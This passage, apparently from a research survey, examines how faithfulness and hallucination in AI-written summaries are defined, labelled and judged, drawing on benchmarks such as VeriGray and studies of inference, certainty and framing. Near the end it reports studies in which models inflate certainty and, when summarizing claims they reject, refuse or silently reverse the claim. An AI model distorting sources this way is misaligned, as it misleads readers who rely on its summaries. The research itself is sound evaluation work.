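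Rashkin and colleagues define when a sentence is attributable to a source in their framework, Attributable to Identified Sources. A sentence s is attributable to a source P if "a generic hearer will, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm" the statement "According to P, s". The hearer first has to know what s means, so "He was 25 years old" is expanded, using the sentences before it, into a statement about George Harrison's age when the album came out. Rashkin and colleagues call this expanded sentence an explicature. They also fix the time at which the hearer interprets it, because "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is true at some dates and false at others.

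These steps clear up pronouns and dates but don't specify how much the hearer knows. In one of the framework's examples, the source gives the running times of *The Fellowship of the Ring*, *The Two Towers* and *The Return of the King* as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the sentence to check gives the length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy as 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the hearer has to know that these three films make up the trilogy. Rashkin and colleagues note that such knowledge varies from person to person. The definition also leaves the "chosen level of confidence" open, so two teams could follow it and still label this sentence differently.

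The researchers told annotators to apply the test strictly and assume nothing beyond the text. Under these instructions, annotators should reject the statement that the New York subway opened in "late 1904" if the source gives only the year. Annotators still disagreed over small gaps. One source referred to the American politician Ann Veneman only as "she" and "Veneman", and three of five annotators rejected an answer that used her full name. When two of the researchers labelled some answers themselves, they were generally stricter about such names than the trained annotators.

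Grammar can affect the test too. If an article reports that the mayor of Lyon opened a bridge but doesn't say that Lyon is in France, many people would still accept "According to the article, the mayor of the French city opened the bridge", because "the French city" only identifies Lyon. They would probably hesitate over "According to the article, Lyon is in France", because it presents the outside fact as the article's main claim.

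Ding and colleagues criticize the generic hearer for ignoring differences in culture and expertise. This objection to the definition is fair, but Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that real annotators differ in these ways and let users of the framework decide where to draw the line.

### A separate label for outside knowledge

In VeriGray, their benchmark of labelled summary sentences, Ding and colleagues label a true addition Out-Dependent, without asking whether a hearer would accept it. In the table, D is again the source, s is the sentence and E is outside knowledge. E ∪ D means E and D combined, ⊭ means "does not entail", and ¬s is the negation of s.

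| Label | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s, and every event, relation or state in s has an equivalent in D | The source contains the same information, perhaps in other words |
| Implicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s, but some part of s has no such equivalent | A reader can deduce the sentence from the source |
| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s | The source rules the sentence out |
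| Fabricated | D ⊭ s, D ⊭ ¬s and E ∪ D ⊭ s | Neither the source nor outside knowledge supports the sentence |
| Out-Dependent | D ⊭ s and E ∪ D ⊨ s | The source supports the sentence only with the help of outside knowledge |

One article in VeriGray reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus had six green jackets by 1986. A summary sentence says he won the Masters Tournament six times. The article doesn't explain what the jacket is for, so D alone doesn't entail the summary sentence. E contains the fact that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket. The summary sentence is Out-Dependent because this fact and the article together support it.

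Another article describes a shortlist for the Booker Prize and mentions that this is the prize's 46th year. A summary calls it the 2014 shortlist. To infer the year, a reader has to know that the prize began in 1969 and has continued every year since. All of Bao's annotators had labelled the summary's sentence consistent with the source. A careful reader who remembers the 2014 shortlist may still not notice that the article doesn't give the year.

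Out-Dependent is more precise than "acceptable background", but some cases are still debatable. E excludes knowledge of the language, and a golf fan could argue that "wear a green jacket" means "win the Masters", much as "take the throne" means "become monarch". On that reading, the article entails the summary, and the label would change to one of the supported classes.

The definition also does not require a sentence to be relevant, because if E alone entails a sentence, E and D together also entail it. A summary of the Lyon story could add that water boils at 100 degrees at sea level, and that sentence would be Out-Dependent, just like the one about the French city. The label only identifies where the support comes from, so someone still has to decide whether the addition belongs in the summary.

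In practice, E was whatever the annotators could find. Two graduate students searched the web with Bing and had to cite a reliable page for each Out-Dependent label, which makes their decisions easy to check. But they would have labeled a true sentence Fabricated if they failed to find support for it.

VeriGray contains 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries. Ding and colleagues labelled 74% of them faithful (61% explicitly supported and 13% implicitly supported). About 15% were unfaithful, and most of those were fabricated. Another 9% were Out-Dependent, and fewer than 1% were Ambiguous.

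The stronger models had a different balance of clear errors and borderline sentences. Only 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful, but another 16% were borderline, labeled Out-Dependent or Ambiguous. Counting those as unfaithful would raise its error rate to about 22%, so the treatment of outside knowledge could affect its score more than its clear errors do. Clear errors were the larger problem for the much smaller Qwen3-8B, with 32% of its sentences unfaithful.

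GPT-5 produced many borderline sentences and few errors, which weakens the argument that true additions are too closely tied to false ones to be treated separately. But GPT-5 had been instructed to use only the passage, so a user who meant that literally could reasonably complain about the additions, even if they were all true.

### When the source is wrong

The additions so far have gone beyond the source without contradicting it. A summary that calls water odorless is harder to classify when the source passage states that water has a smell, because the summary corrects the source. Bao and colleagues count the correction as a hallucination, but their "benign" label could also seem to fit, since outside knowledge supports the correction.

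VeriGray's definitions have the same problem. The passage entails that water is not odorless, so the summary is Contradicting. The summary also meets the condition for Out-Dependent, because outside knowledge entails it and the passage does not. Ding and colleagues avoid this overlap by assuming that the source document and outside knowledge never contradict each other.

They need that assumption because, in standard logic, a set of statements that contains a contradiction entails every statement. If E ∪ D contained both "water has a smell" and "water is odorless", it would entail any sentence a summary could contain, so no sentence could be Fabricated. Qi and colleagues make a similar assumption, that the news articles they use are correct. Their assumption is reasonable for choosing test material, but users will sometimes summarize documents that contain mistakes.

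Both the strict and the lenient convention call the odorless summary unfaithful, because both reject contradictions of the source. But at least one argument for leniency would also justify accepting this summary. If an addition is welcome because it helps the reader, a correction should be even more welcome to someone who wants to learn about water.

A silent correction hides the mistake and makes the passage look reliable, which would mislead a teacher deciding whether to use it in class. The summary could instead read: "The passage claims that water has a smell, but pure water is odorless." This version would not mislead the teacher, but an annotator checking every claim against the passage would still have to reject the second half. This suggests that a good rule for corrections should consider whether the summary presents them as coming from the source.

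### Changing the criterion given to a judge

Language models now do much of the labelling, and the convention they follow depends partly on their instructions. *DR$^{3}$-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that research a topic and write a report, instructs the judging model to accept a statement that is an inference from or extension of the source, or even one that has relevant content in the source for only some part of it. A sentence about the mayor opening the Lyon bridge could pass under that rule with a made-up price attached. The rule is thus looser than the lenient convention described earlier, which rejects inventions.

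Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured how much such instructions matter. They studied question answering, where benchmarks usually supply a short reference answer for each question. Three small models each answered the same 300 questions, drawn from three datasets, for a total of 900 answers. One human annotator labelled all 900 and a second independently labelled 300 of them; their agreement had a kappa of 0.808.

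The study compares two definitions of a hallucination. Let a be an answer, R the reference answer and c one of the claims in a. A label of 1 means that the answer contains a hallucination. In the formulas, ∃ means "there is", ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and":

y_faith(a, R) = 1 if ∃ c ∈ claims(a): R ⊭ c

y_fact(a, R) = 1 if ∃ c ∈ claims(a): R ⊨ ¬c ∨ (verifiable(c) ∧ ¬true(c))

An answer fails the faithfulness criterion if it contains even one claim that the reference does not support. It fails the factual criterion only if a claim contradicts the reference, or is false and specific enough to check.

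Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the reference is "Paris". Both criteria accept "Paris", and both reject "Lyon" and "Paris, founded in 1887". They disagree about "Paris, on the Seine", which is true but is not in the reference. Both would reject the water example, because even the factual criterion rejects a true claim that contradicts the reference.

Seven language models then judged the answers under different prompts. One prompt stated the faithfulness criterion and told the judge not to use outside knowledge. Another stated the factual criterion and explained that a detail missing from the reference is not a contradiction. The table gives each judge's agreement with the human annotator (Cohen's kappa), first under the faithfulness prompt and then under the factual prompt. Each column covers the 300 answers written by one model.

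| Judge | Llama-3-8B's answers | Gemma-2-9B's answers | Mistral-7B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.306 → 0.779 | 0.240 → 0.766 | 0.021 → 0.619 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.530 → 0.756 | 0.498 → 0.770 | 0.194 → 0.626 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.712 → 0.764 | 0.740 → 0.764 | 0.693 → 0.706 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.370 → 0.303 | 0.227 → 0.470 | 0.278 → 0.218 |

The gains came mainly from answers that the judges had rejected and the human had accepted. Of the 166 Llama-3-8B answers that the human accepted, GPT-5.4 rejected 110 under the faithfulness prompt and 20 under the factual prompt. It also missed 13 hallucinations under the factual prompt instead of one, but the overall agreement was far better. The small model Llama-3-8B was an exception among the judges. It became too ready to accept answers under the factual prompt, and its agreement fell on two of the three sets.

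Two more tests support the explanation that true additions caused most of the disagreement. When the researchers removed the extra material from answers and kept the faithfulness prompt, the share of acceptable answers wrongly rejected fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. The factual prompt was also longer and included a decision tree, so they tested GPT-5-mini with a detailed version of the faithfulness prompt and a short version of the factual one. Changing the criterion improved agreement, but the amount of detail had no detectable effect.

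The human labels followed the factual criterion. The annotators compared each answer with the reference, looked up claims they couldn't settle from it, and didn't penalize true additions. A judge told to apply the same rule should agree with them more often, so higher agreement here doesn't mean that the factual criterion is better. Valjakka and colleagues didn't collect human labels under the faithfulness criterion, and the faithfulness prompt might have shown higher agreement with such labels.

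This also changes how to interpret the difference between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Under the faithfulness prompt, Opus rejected only 27 of the 166 answers that the human had accepted, although it had the same instruction to reject anything the reference didn't support. The researchers don't know why. GPT-5.4 may have followed the instruction literally, while Opus tended to grade answers on whether they were true. If so, GPT-5.4's kappa of 0.306 reflects a criterion that the human wasn't using, and Opus would be the less suitable judge for a benchmark that needs strict labels.

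The effect is probably not the same size in summarization. A reference answer may be a single word, so almost any full-sentence answer goes beyond it. A summary is shorter than its source, and in VeriGray only 9% of sentences were true additions. Valjakka and colleagues also stress that faithfulness is often the right aim for summaries. On a summarization benchmark with strict labels, the danger would be the opposite error, in which a judge accepts a sentence about Juncker's title because the title is correct according to its background knowledge.

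## Reasonable inferences that the source does not state

Annotators can look up whether Lyon is in France, but they have to decide for themselves whether the two-sentence source justifies saying that the ministers "boycotted" the bridge opening. Annotators who know the same facts can still disagree about this.

### Three standards of inference

Suppose an article reports that two parents rescued their son from a pit but doesn't explain how, and a summary reads "The parents jumped in and rescued the boy." "Jumped in" can mean "intervened", which the article would support, but here it means that they jumped into the pit.

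Under a logical standard, a statement is faithful only if the source entails it. The statement that the parents "jumped in" fails this standard because they could have lowered a ladder instead.

Annotators could instead accept whatever a typical reader would conclude from the source, even if it might be false. Most readers would conclude that the parents were frightened, although the article doesn't mention their feelings. They would probably disagree about "jumped in", which may seem obvious to someone who pictures a shallow ditch but not to someone who pictures a well.

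The most permissive standard, plausibility, accepts any statement that the source does not settle but gives at least some reason to believe. "Jumped in" passes because parents often climb in after a child.

| Statement | Does it follow logically? | Would a typical reader conclude it? | Is it plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy had been in the pit. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The parents were frightened. | No | Yes | Yes |
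| The parents jumped into the pit. | No | Readers differ | Yes |
| Two ministers boycotted the opening. | No | Readers differ | Yes |
| The two ministers had quarrelled with the mayor. | No | No | Yes |

The answers about typical readers are guesses, since nobody has polled readers of these invented stories.

Further information can overturn a probable conclusion, but not one that follows logically from the text. If a later paragraph mentioned a rope, readers would stop believing that the parents had jumped in. A later statement that the boy had never been in the pit, however, would contradict the report of the rescue. An annotator can therefore confirm a logical conclusion by finding the passage that entails it, but has to read the whole source before accepting a probable one.

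The definitions in the VeriGray benchmark use the logical standard, so Ding and colleagues would have to label "jumped in" Fabricated. Parents often climb in after a child, which makes the claim more likely, but the source still doesn't entail it. An invented detail with no such support, such as a helicopter, would get the same label.

In practice the rules are sometimes looser. If an article quotes a named person, a summary may state the quoted claim as fact. For example, if the mayor of Lyon is quoted as saying a bridge is safe, the summary may say that the bridge is safe, even though the mayor could be wrong. If the person quoted is anonymous, the summary must express uncertainty.

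Another VeriGray article, about an explosion at an industrial plant, mentions an earlier one in July 2013. A summary calls the 2013 explosion the plant's last before the new one. Ding and colleagues labelled this Out-Dependent because confirming it takes outside information. But a reader could infer it from the article alone by assuming that the journalist would have mentioned a more recent explosion. Two of the three annotators who had labelled the sentence for Bao's earlier benchmark chose "Questionable", the label for cases on which people may differ.

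### Who the typical reader is

Researchers who study textual inference usually tell annotators to accept a statement if someone reading the text would typically infer it. This stops annotators from rejecting everyday conclusions because of far-fetched exceptions. Prompts for detectors contain similar wording. Seo and colleagues told language models that the document need not support a statement explicitly but should "strongly" imply it, and the experiments in *FaithLens* (2025) used the same instruction.

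Neither instruction specifies who the reader is or how confident that reader has to be. Annotators have to guess what other people would conclude, and most will probably imagine someone much like themselves. Sometimes there is no typical reader, as with the sentence pairs on which Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found two clusters of judgements.

Seo and colleagues examined a case in which the Irish betting company Paddy Power had deleted an offensive tweet. Its spokesperson said, "It was a joke, and no offense was meant." According to a summary, the company "apologizes". OpenAI's o3-mini accepted the summary on the grounds that the company had "effectively apologized", but the researchers considered the case ambiguous. A reader who writes public statements for a living might notice that the spokesperson never said sorry, and conclude that the company had decided not to apologize.

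The wording of the prompt also affects how many inferences a model accepts. Seo and colleagues tried a stricter prompt, under which a statement fails if any of its information is missing from the document. About 60 of their ambiguous cases involved documents with incomplete information or indirect hints. OpenAI's o1 accepted 87% of these under the "strongly implied" prompt and 60% under the stricter one, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 58% and 40%. The stricter prompt also included nine worked examples, so the stricter rule may not explain the whole difference. The two models were almost 30 points apart under the "strongly implied" prompt, which suggests that the phrase doesn't set a definite threshold.

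### Whether common inferences should count as faithful

One argument for accepting common inferences is that people read a summary in place of its source. If almost everyone who read the rescue article would conclude that the parents were frightened, a summary that mentions their fear gives its readers a belief they would have formed from the article itself.

Ordinary conversation also depends on such inferences. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that cooperative speakers give enough information but not too much, so they leave out what their listeners already know. Ramprasad, Ferracane and Lipton (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, use this observation to explain why summaries of conversations contain claims that no speaker made. Parents deciding who will pick up a child from kindergarten don't remind each other that he is their son, so a summary that calls him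 their son adds only what they took for granted.

This argument is most convincing when the speaker or writer relied on the audience to draw the conclusion. It is weaker for "boycotted", because nothing in the Lyon story shows that the journalist meant to suggest a protest.

The inferences most readers draw also depend on what they know. Ramprasad and colleagues point out that inferring diabetes from a conversation about blood sugar has more serious consequences than inferring a family relationship. Many lay readers might infer diabetes, while physicians would know other reasons to discuss a patient's blood sugar. If the summary is going into a medical record, what most lay readers would infer is the wrong standard. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators flag and skip any summary that took specialist expertise to evaluate properly. This avoids uninformed labels, but it doesn't settle which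 inferences are acceptable in specialist documents, where a wrong inference can do the most harm.

Even within one group of readers, the share who draw an inference is different from the probability that it is true. Suppose every reader of the Lyon story thinks there is a 60% chance that the ministers stayed away in protest. All of them would call a protest more likely than not, so the inference would have unanimous support even though each reader sees a 40% chance that it is false.

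Probable conclusions also become less probable when someone chains them together. A summarizer might reason that the ministers stayed away by choice, that they did so in protest, that the protest was against the mayor, that it was about the cost of the bridge, and that the government therefore opposes the project. The probability that all the steps are right is

P(s₁ and s₂ and … and sₙ) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ given s₁) × … × P(sₙ given all earlier steps)

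If each of the five steps is 90% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all five are correct is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With seven such steps it is about 48%, so the whole account is more likely wrong than right even though each step is likely. Logical conclusions don't become less likely as steps are added, because each step has a probability of 1.

An annotator can avoid part of the problem by comparing the final statement directly with the source instead of approving one step at a time. Few readers of the Lyon story would conclude that the government opposes the bridge. But if a summary makes five separate inferences, each 90% likely, the chance that all are true is 59% if they are independent, and between 50% and 90% if they are related. Each sentence could therefore pass the typical-reader test even though the summary had a substantial chance of containing a false claim.

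### Circumstantial inference in dialogue

Ramprasad and colleagues introduced the term "circumstantial inference" for claims that rest on indirect evidence in a conversation. They had GPT-4 and a smaller model, Alpaca-13B, summarize short dialogues from SAMSum, a collection of chats that linguists wrote for research, and DialogSum, a collection of spoken conversations. Other researchers had already annotated older models' summaries of the same dialogues. Those models, which included BART, were trained specifically for summarization.

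Two professional fact-checkers marked every span in the new summaries that misrepresented the dialogue or lacked evidence in it. Their instructions exempted common knowledge and logical inferences. Their spans overlapped with an F1 score of about 67%. One of the researchers, a linguist, then sorted by type the errors in these summaries and in BART's.

In one dialogue, Greg calls Betsy "honey" and asks her to pick up Johnny, and they discuss whose day it is at the kindergarten. GPT-4's summary refers to "their son Johnny". The dialogue doesn't logically imply that Johnny is their son, since he could be a nephew or Greg's son from an earlier marriage, but most readers would probably conclude that he is.

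Another summary, which says that Peyton is Cameron's daughter, has weaker support. In the dialogue, Peyton has been asking Cameron for a video game, and Cameron replies, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." A reader has to guess that Peyton is a child rather than a partner, and then that the child is a girl. Both summaries contain circumstantial inferences, but a rule based on what typical readers would infer could accept "son" and reject "daughter".

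About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained an inconsistency. Circumstantial inferences made up roughly 38% of the errors by GPT-4 and Alpaca together, but only 1% of BART's. A drop in other kinds of error can't fully explain this higher share, although logical errors did fall from over half of the total to 17%. More than 30% of the newer models' summaries contained errors. If circumstantial inferences had been equally common in BART's summaries, BART would have made about 38 times as many errors in total as the newer models, or more than eleven in an average summary of a short chat.

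GPT-4's 23% rate of inconsistent summaries depends on whether annotators count these inferences as errors. Ramprasad and colleagues argue that many of them are reasonable in everyday conversation. If 38% of GPT-4's faulty summaries had a circumstantial inference as their only error, accepting those inferences would lower the rate to about 14%. This estimate is rough because the 38% combines two models and a summary can contain several errors.

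ChatGPT was less accurate at detecting inconsistencies in the newer models' summaries than in the older models'. When the researchers asked it directly whether a summary was consistent with its dialogue, its balanced accuracy was 73% for the older models and 60% for GPT-4 and Alpaca. Four detectors based on entailment or question answering did no better than chance on either group, scoring between 40% and 51%.

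The researchers then gave ChatGPT a separate prompt for each type of error and added a step that rated how well the dialogue supported each suspicious span. With a few examples added, this method reached 70% balanced accuracy on the newer summaries, compared with 65% for a similar method that used one general prompt. They report that the separate prompts notably improved detection of circumstantial inferences.

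Part of this improvement may come from a change in what counted as an error. The general prompt asked for spans that the dialogue didn't support, so ChatGPT could reasonably have accepted "their son". One of the separate prompts defined circumstantial inference and told ChatGPT to list every example as an error.

These results describe models from 2023. VeriGray covers newer models but doesn't give an updated rate, because it uses the label Fabricated both for conclusions that are only probable and for pure inventions. That label covers 12% of its sentences.

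### Stories and the Ambiguity Rewrite Metric

Inference matters even more in fiction, because writers often leave readers to work out what happened. *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (Subbiah, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) describes a story about an abduction by strange figures. A summary calls them aliens. Many readers find that reasonable, while others object that the story never identifies the figures.

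Two of the researchers re-examined the 96 summaries in *STORYSUMM*, a benchmark that Subbiah and colleagues had published a year earlier, and labelled each of the 568 sentences objective or subjective. A clearly false sentence could still be objective. Subjective sentences had features that lead careful readers to different verdicts, such as a small assumed detail or an explicit statement of something the story only implies. Most of the sentences that *STORYSUMM* had labelled unfaithful were also subjective, so many of its apparent errors involve some interpretation.

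Human writers have the same difficulty. Three graduate students summarized 15 of the stories, and three annotators gave the same label to 76% of the students' sentences. The figure was 73% for language models' summaries of the same stories, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The Ambiguity Rewrite Metric (ARM) uses a language model to edit the summary rather than label it. The model receives the story, the summary and one sentence from the summary. If the sentence is inconsistent with the story or open to interpretation, the model rewrites it with as few changes as possible. Otherwise, it repeats the sentence unchanged. The sentence passes if the output is identical to the original.

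The amount of rewriting can also serve as a score. One version counts the separate problems in the model's explanation of its changes. Another uses edit distance, the smallest number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn s into r. Deleting "jumped in and" from the rescue summary takes three edits, and so does changing "boycotted" to "did not attend". Changing "Sunday" to "Friday" in the Lyon example takes only one, although that summary is the only one that is indisputably wrong. Edit distance may therefore have little to do with how serious an error is.

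The metric also has a built-in labelling convention, because its prompt includes an instruction to rewrite any minor detail that is "reasonable but not explicitly stated in the story". "Jumped in" would therefore fail even if every reader accepted it.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the editor, ARM identified subjective sentences with a balanced accuracy of 69%. Asking the same model directly, with a few examples, gave a lower balanced accuracy (66%) but a higher macro F1 score (0.62 against 0.53). The amount of rewriting depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-4 rewrote 203 sentences with the ARM prompt and 486 with a prompt that asked it to fix only subjective wording.

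Subbiah and colleagues tested whether rewriting helps people agree, using Claude's rewrites from the prompt about subjective wording. Three freelancers judged each claim after seeing either the original or the rewrite, at random, in its summary. They then saw the other version and chose the better one.

| Result | Original claims | Rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| All three annotators gave the same label | 36.4% | 57.5% |
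| At least two annotators called the claim faithful | 20.5% | 89.4% |
| Annotators preferred this version | 23.1% | 76.9% |

Some of the 21-percentage-point rise in unanimous agreement may be due to chance, because annotators called most of the rewrites faithful. The percentages fit a sample of 44 original claims and 47 rewrites. If annotators chose between only two labels, Fleiss's kappa must have been between −0.05 and 0.13 for the originals and 0.03 and 0.24 for the rewrites. Agreement beyond chance was therefore low for both, and the published figures don't show whether it improved.

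After rewriting, the share of claims that annotators called faithful rose from 20.5% to 89.4%, a much larger increase than the one in agreement. The rewrites usually replaced a doubtful claim with one that was easier to support. Clearer wording alone should have raised agreement without changing the verdicts so much. Readers who agree that strange figures abducted someone can still disagree about whether calling them "aliens" is faithful, so a benchmark that contains the original sentence still needs a rule for it.

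Replacing the claim can be what an editor wants, and the annotators preferred the rewrites about three times in four. But it can remove an interpretation that readers need. If the point of the story is that aliens have arrived, a summary that mentions only strange figures may puzzle readers. Subbiah and colleagues accept that spelling out what an author implied may be appropriate when a summary is supposed to interpret the story.

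A summary can sometimes keep an inference and mark it as one, as in "strange figures, apparently aliens" or "two ministers stayed away, possibly in protest". The annotator then has to judge whether the source justifies "possibly", which is easier than deciding why the ministers stayed away.

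## Wording that changes emphasis or can be read two ways

"Possibly in protest" is a weaker claim than "in protest". A summary can also mislead through its choice of facts or a phrase that could modify either of two words. These problems need different checks, though people often call them all paraphrase errors.

A summary can overstate its source by turning "may" into "does", or a result in some patients into a rule about patients in general. An entailment test can catch this because the source doesn't entail the stronger claim. A summary can also create misleading emphasis through selection, order or tone. Checking each sentence against the source doesn't reveal this, as with the headline "Ministers miss new bridge". If a sentence has two readings and the source supports only one, its label depends on which reading the annotator has in mind.

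### Claims that become stronger

A radiologist saw extra empty space behind a patient's breastbone and named chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) as one possible explanation. When a small language model, Qwen3-8B, paraphrased the report, it left out "possibly" and attributed the space to COPD. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From 'May' to 'Is'* that a doctor who relied on the paraphrase might start treating COPD too soon.

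"COPD possibly explains the space" does not entail "COPD explains the space", so a paraphrase that drops "possibly" fails an entailment test. Likewise, "some patients improved" does not entail "patients improve". The strict convention rejects both changes. An annotator following the lenient convention has to decide whether the added certainty is an invention or just loose wording.

The largest study of such changes in summaries is Peters and Chin-Yee's *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025). They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles, and looked for three kinds of broad claim: a general statement without a number or qualifier (such as "parental warmth is protective"), a result in the present tense, and a recommendation to act. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad claim. The table shows how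 many of the 100 summaries contained one, first when the model was simply asked for a summary and then when it was also told not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made most models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for physicians. The odds of containing a broad claim were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts'. Because this ratio compares odds rather than rates, if half of the experts' summaries had contained a broad claim, about 83% of the models' would have.

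Some of the changes behind these figures are serious. One abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide, at two specific weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, without mentioning the doses or the 26-week period.

Other wording changes are easier to defend. An abstract reported that coffee "did not result in significantly more" of one kind of extra heartbeat than avoiding caffeine, which GPT-3.5 summarized as "does not significantly increase." Peters and Chin-Yee count this change to the present tense as broadening, because the past tense limits a result to the people in the study. Many annotators would accept the present tense as the normal way to report a finding.

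An annotator who didn't apply the tense rule would get very different rates. The study breaks down its results by type of claim for the four older models. Under every prompt, the number of summaries that introduced a broad claim where the abstract had none equaled the number that switched from the past tense to the present. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad claims are sometimes justified and can make science easier to follow, but they argue that a user who asks only for a summary hasn't asked for a broader conclusion.

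Belem and colleagues had five more recent models paraphrase 397 single sentences reporting scientific findings, and also rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times*. GPT-5.4-mini then compared each rewrite with its original and judged which expressed more certainty. Certainty changed in 37.5% to 64% of the paraphrases and in up to 75% of the news versions. Averaged over both tasks, three of the five models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, while the other two raised and lowered it about equally often.

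Larger models had the same problem. In the news task, GPT-5.4 changed the certainty in 46% of its sentences, Claude Opus 4.7 in 56% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 70%. News articles that people had written about the same findings differed from the originals in only 23.9% of cases, although their writers had other material and other aims. Instructions to keep the meaning, invent nothing and preserve certainty lowered the news-task average from 64.3% to 41.9%.

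These rates include slight differences, and people often disagree about whether certainty has changed. When 129 people compared pairs of texts for Belem and colleagues, their agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25). The rates are lower for longer texts. When the models summarized or rewrote whole abstracts, certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the claims that had a counterpart in the output, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. Nobody has yet checked the method for longer texts against human judgements as thoroughly as the method for sentences.

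It can also be unclear whether a hedge was part of the claim. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese YouTube videos mostly lost conversational hedges. A speaker who hesitates may doubt the claim or may just be looking for a word, and a transcript doesn't always show which.

### Claims that become weaker

"The treatment works" entails "the treatment may work", but not the reverse, so a summary that changes "works" to "may work" passes a strictly logical test. Readers will still take "may" as a sign of doubt, because a cooperative writer who knew the treatment worked would say so.

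Rubrics for judging summaries pay more attention to overstatement than to understatement. The checklist in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has six questions about certainty. Four of them cover only overconfidence, such as omitting "may" or "suggests". Only one, on whether the summary reflects probabilities accurately, would clearly apply to a claim that had become too weak.

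Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, do count weakening a claim as unfaithful. They wrote 940 pairs of documents. Each document is about 264 words long and presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The documents in a pair differ only in the claim, and models generally accept one version and reject the other, for example as medical misinformation. A language model then sorted summaries of these documents into eight types.

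| Type of summary | Accepted as faithful? |
|---|---|
| Reports the claim at its original strength | Yes |
| Reports the claim and adds a separate, explicit disclaimer | Yes |
| Weakens the claim, for example from "confirmed" to "claims" | No |
| Inserts a judgement such as "falsely" or "debunked" | No |
| Summarizes part of the document, then corrects it | No |
| Treats the document as fiction, satire or a hypothetical case | No |
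| Refuses to summarize | No |
| Reports the opposite of the claim without saying so | No |

An ordinary entailment test could pass "the study claims", since a study that confirms something also claims it. The paired documents strengthen the case for counting this wording as unfaithful, because they provide evidence that a single summary can't. If a model writes "confirmed" for the claim it accepts and "claims" for the one it rejects, the doubt must come from the model, since the rest of the document is the same.

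All 22 models and training checkpoints were faithful less often to claims they rejected. The difference ranged from 3.8 percentage points for a small model without safety training to 32.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was faithful to 66.7% of the documents it disagreed with. The judge's labels were highly consistent, with a kappa of 0.952 for faithful versus unfaithful and 0.869 for the eight types.

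Weakened claims explain little of this, at least in the models with detailed figures. On safety-related topics, Claude's most common failure was refusing to write a summary. The open model Tulu-3 70B was faithful to 90.9% of the rejected claims on such topics before it was trained on pairs of preferred and dispreferred answers, and to 36.3% afterwards. Silent reversals rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, while weakened claims rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%. Counting weakened claims as faithful would therefore raise the later score by only about five points, and the reversals would be unfaithful under any convention.

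The rubric's treatment of disclaimers is sensible. A summarizer can report a doubtful health claim as written and then add that other evidence contradicts it, so the reader can tell the document's view from the summarizer's. Some editors would still prefer to write that a dubious study "claims" its result, and an annotator who shared that preference could pass summaries that use the word without misreading anything.

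### Supported sentences that mislead

An article reports good evidence that medical cannabis helps with chronic pain, multiple sclerosis and nausea from chemotherapy, but little or no convincing evidence that it helps with other conditions, such as depression, headaches and epilepsy. Koupaee and colleagues quote a summary of the article in which a group of MPs calls for medical cannabis to be legal, "but there is limited or no convincing evidence that it works".

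The last clause comes almost word for word from the article, so a checker that looks for matching phrases would probably pass it. But the summary leaves out the list of conditions, and most readers will take "it works" to cover every medical use, which contradicts the article. An entailment test can catch the error if the checker first works out how someone who has only the summary would understand "it works".

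Restoring the lost context makes the sentence accurate: "There is little convincing evidence that medical cannabis helps with depression, headaches or epilepsy." But if that were the whole summary, readers would still conclude that the case for medical cannabis was weak. Checking each sentence separately could not reveal this fault, because the problem is what the summary leaves out.

Numbers can mislead in the same way. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) discusses a German newspaper's report that "only half" of poll respondents considered the public broadcaster ARD's programmes politically balanced and 22% thought they leaned left. Both figures may be right, but the newspaper doesn't say what the remaining respondents, more than a quarter of the total, thought.

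Tone is harder to separate from fact. In *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025), Pastorino and Moosavi give two summaries of an article about mislabelled meat in South Africa. The journalist's version reports a study's finding that shops sold donkey, water buffalo and goat as burgers and sausages. A model's version describes "a growing scandal over the sale of meat products that contain animals". Pastorino and Moosavi consider both compatible with the facts, but an annotator could also reject the model's version as unsupported, because whether there is a scandal and whether it is growing are partly factual questions.

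Pastorino and Moosavi call a summary framed if it presents a story through a recognizable interpretation, whether by emphasis, omission, loaded words or blame. Three GPT models voted on whether each of 15,499 summaries of BBC articles was framed, and an expert labelled 320 of them. Agreement between the vote and the expert's labels had a kappa of about 0.62. After using the expert's labels to correct the models' votes, Pastorino and Moosavi estimated that journalists framed about 53% of political stories and 31% of stories on health and science. Many of the larger language models had higher rates.

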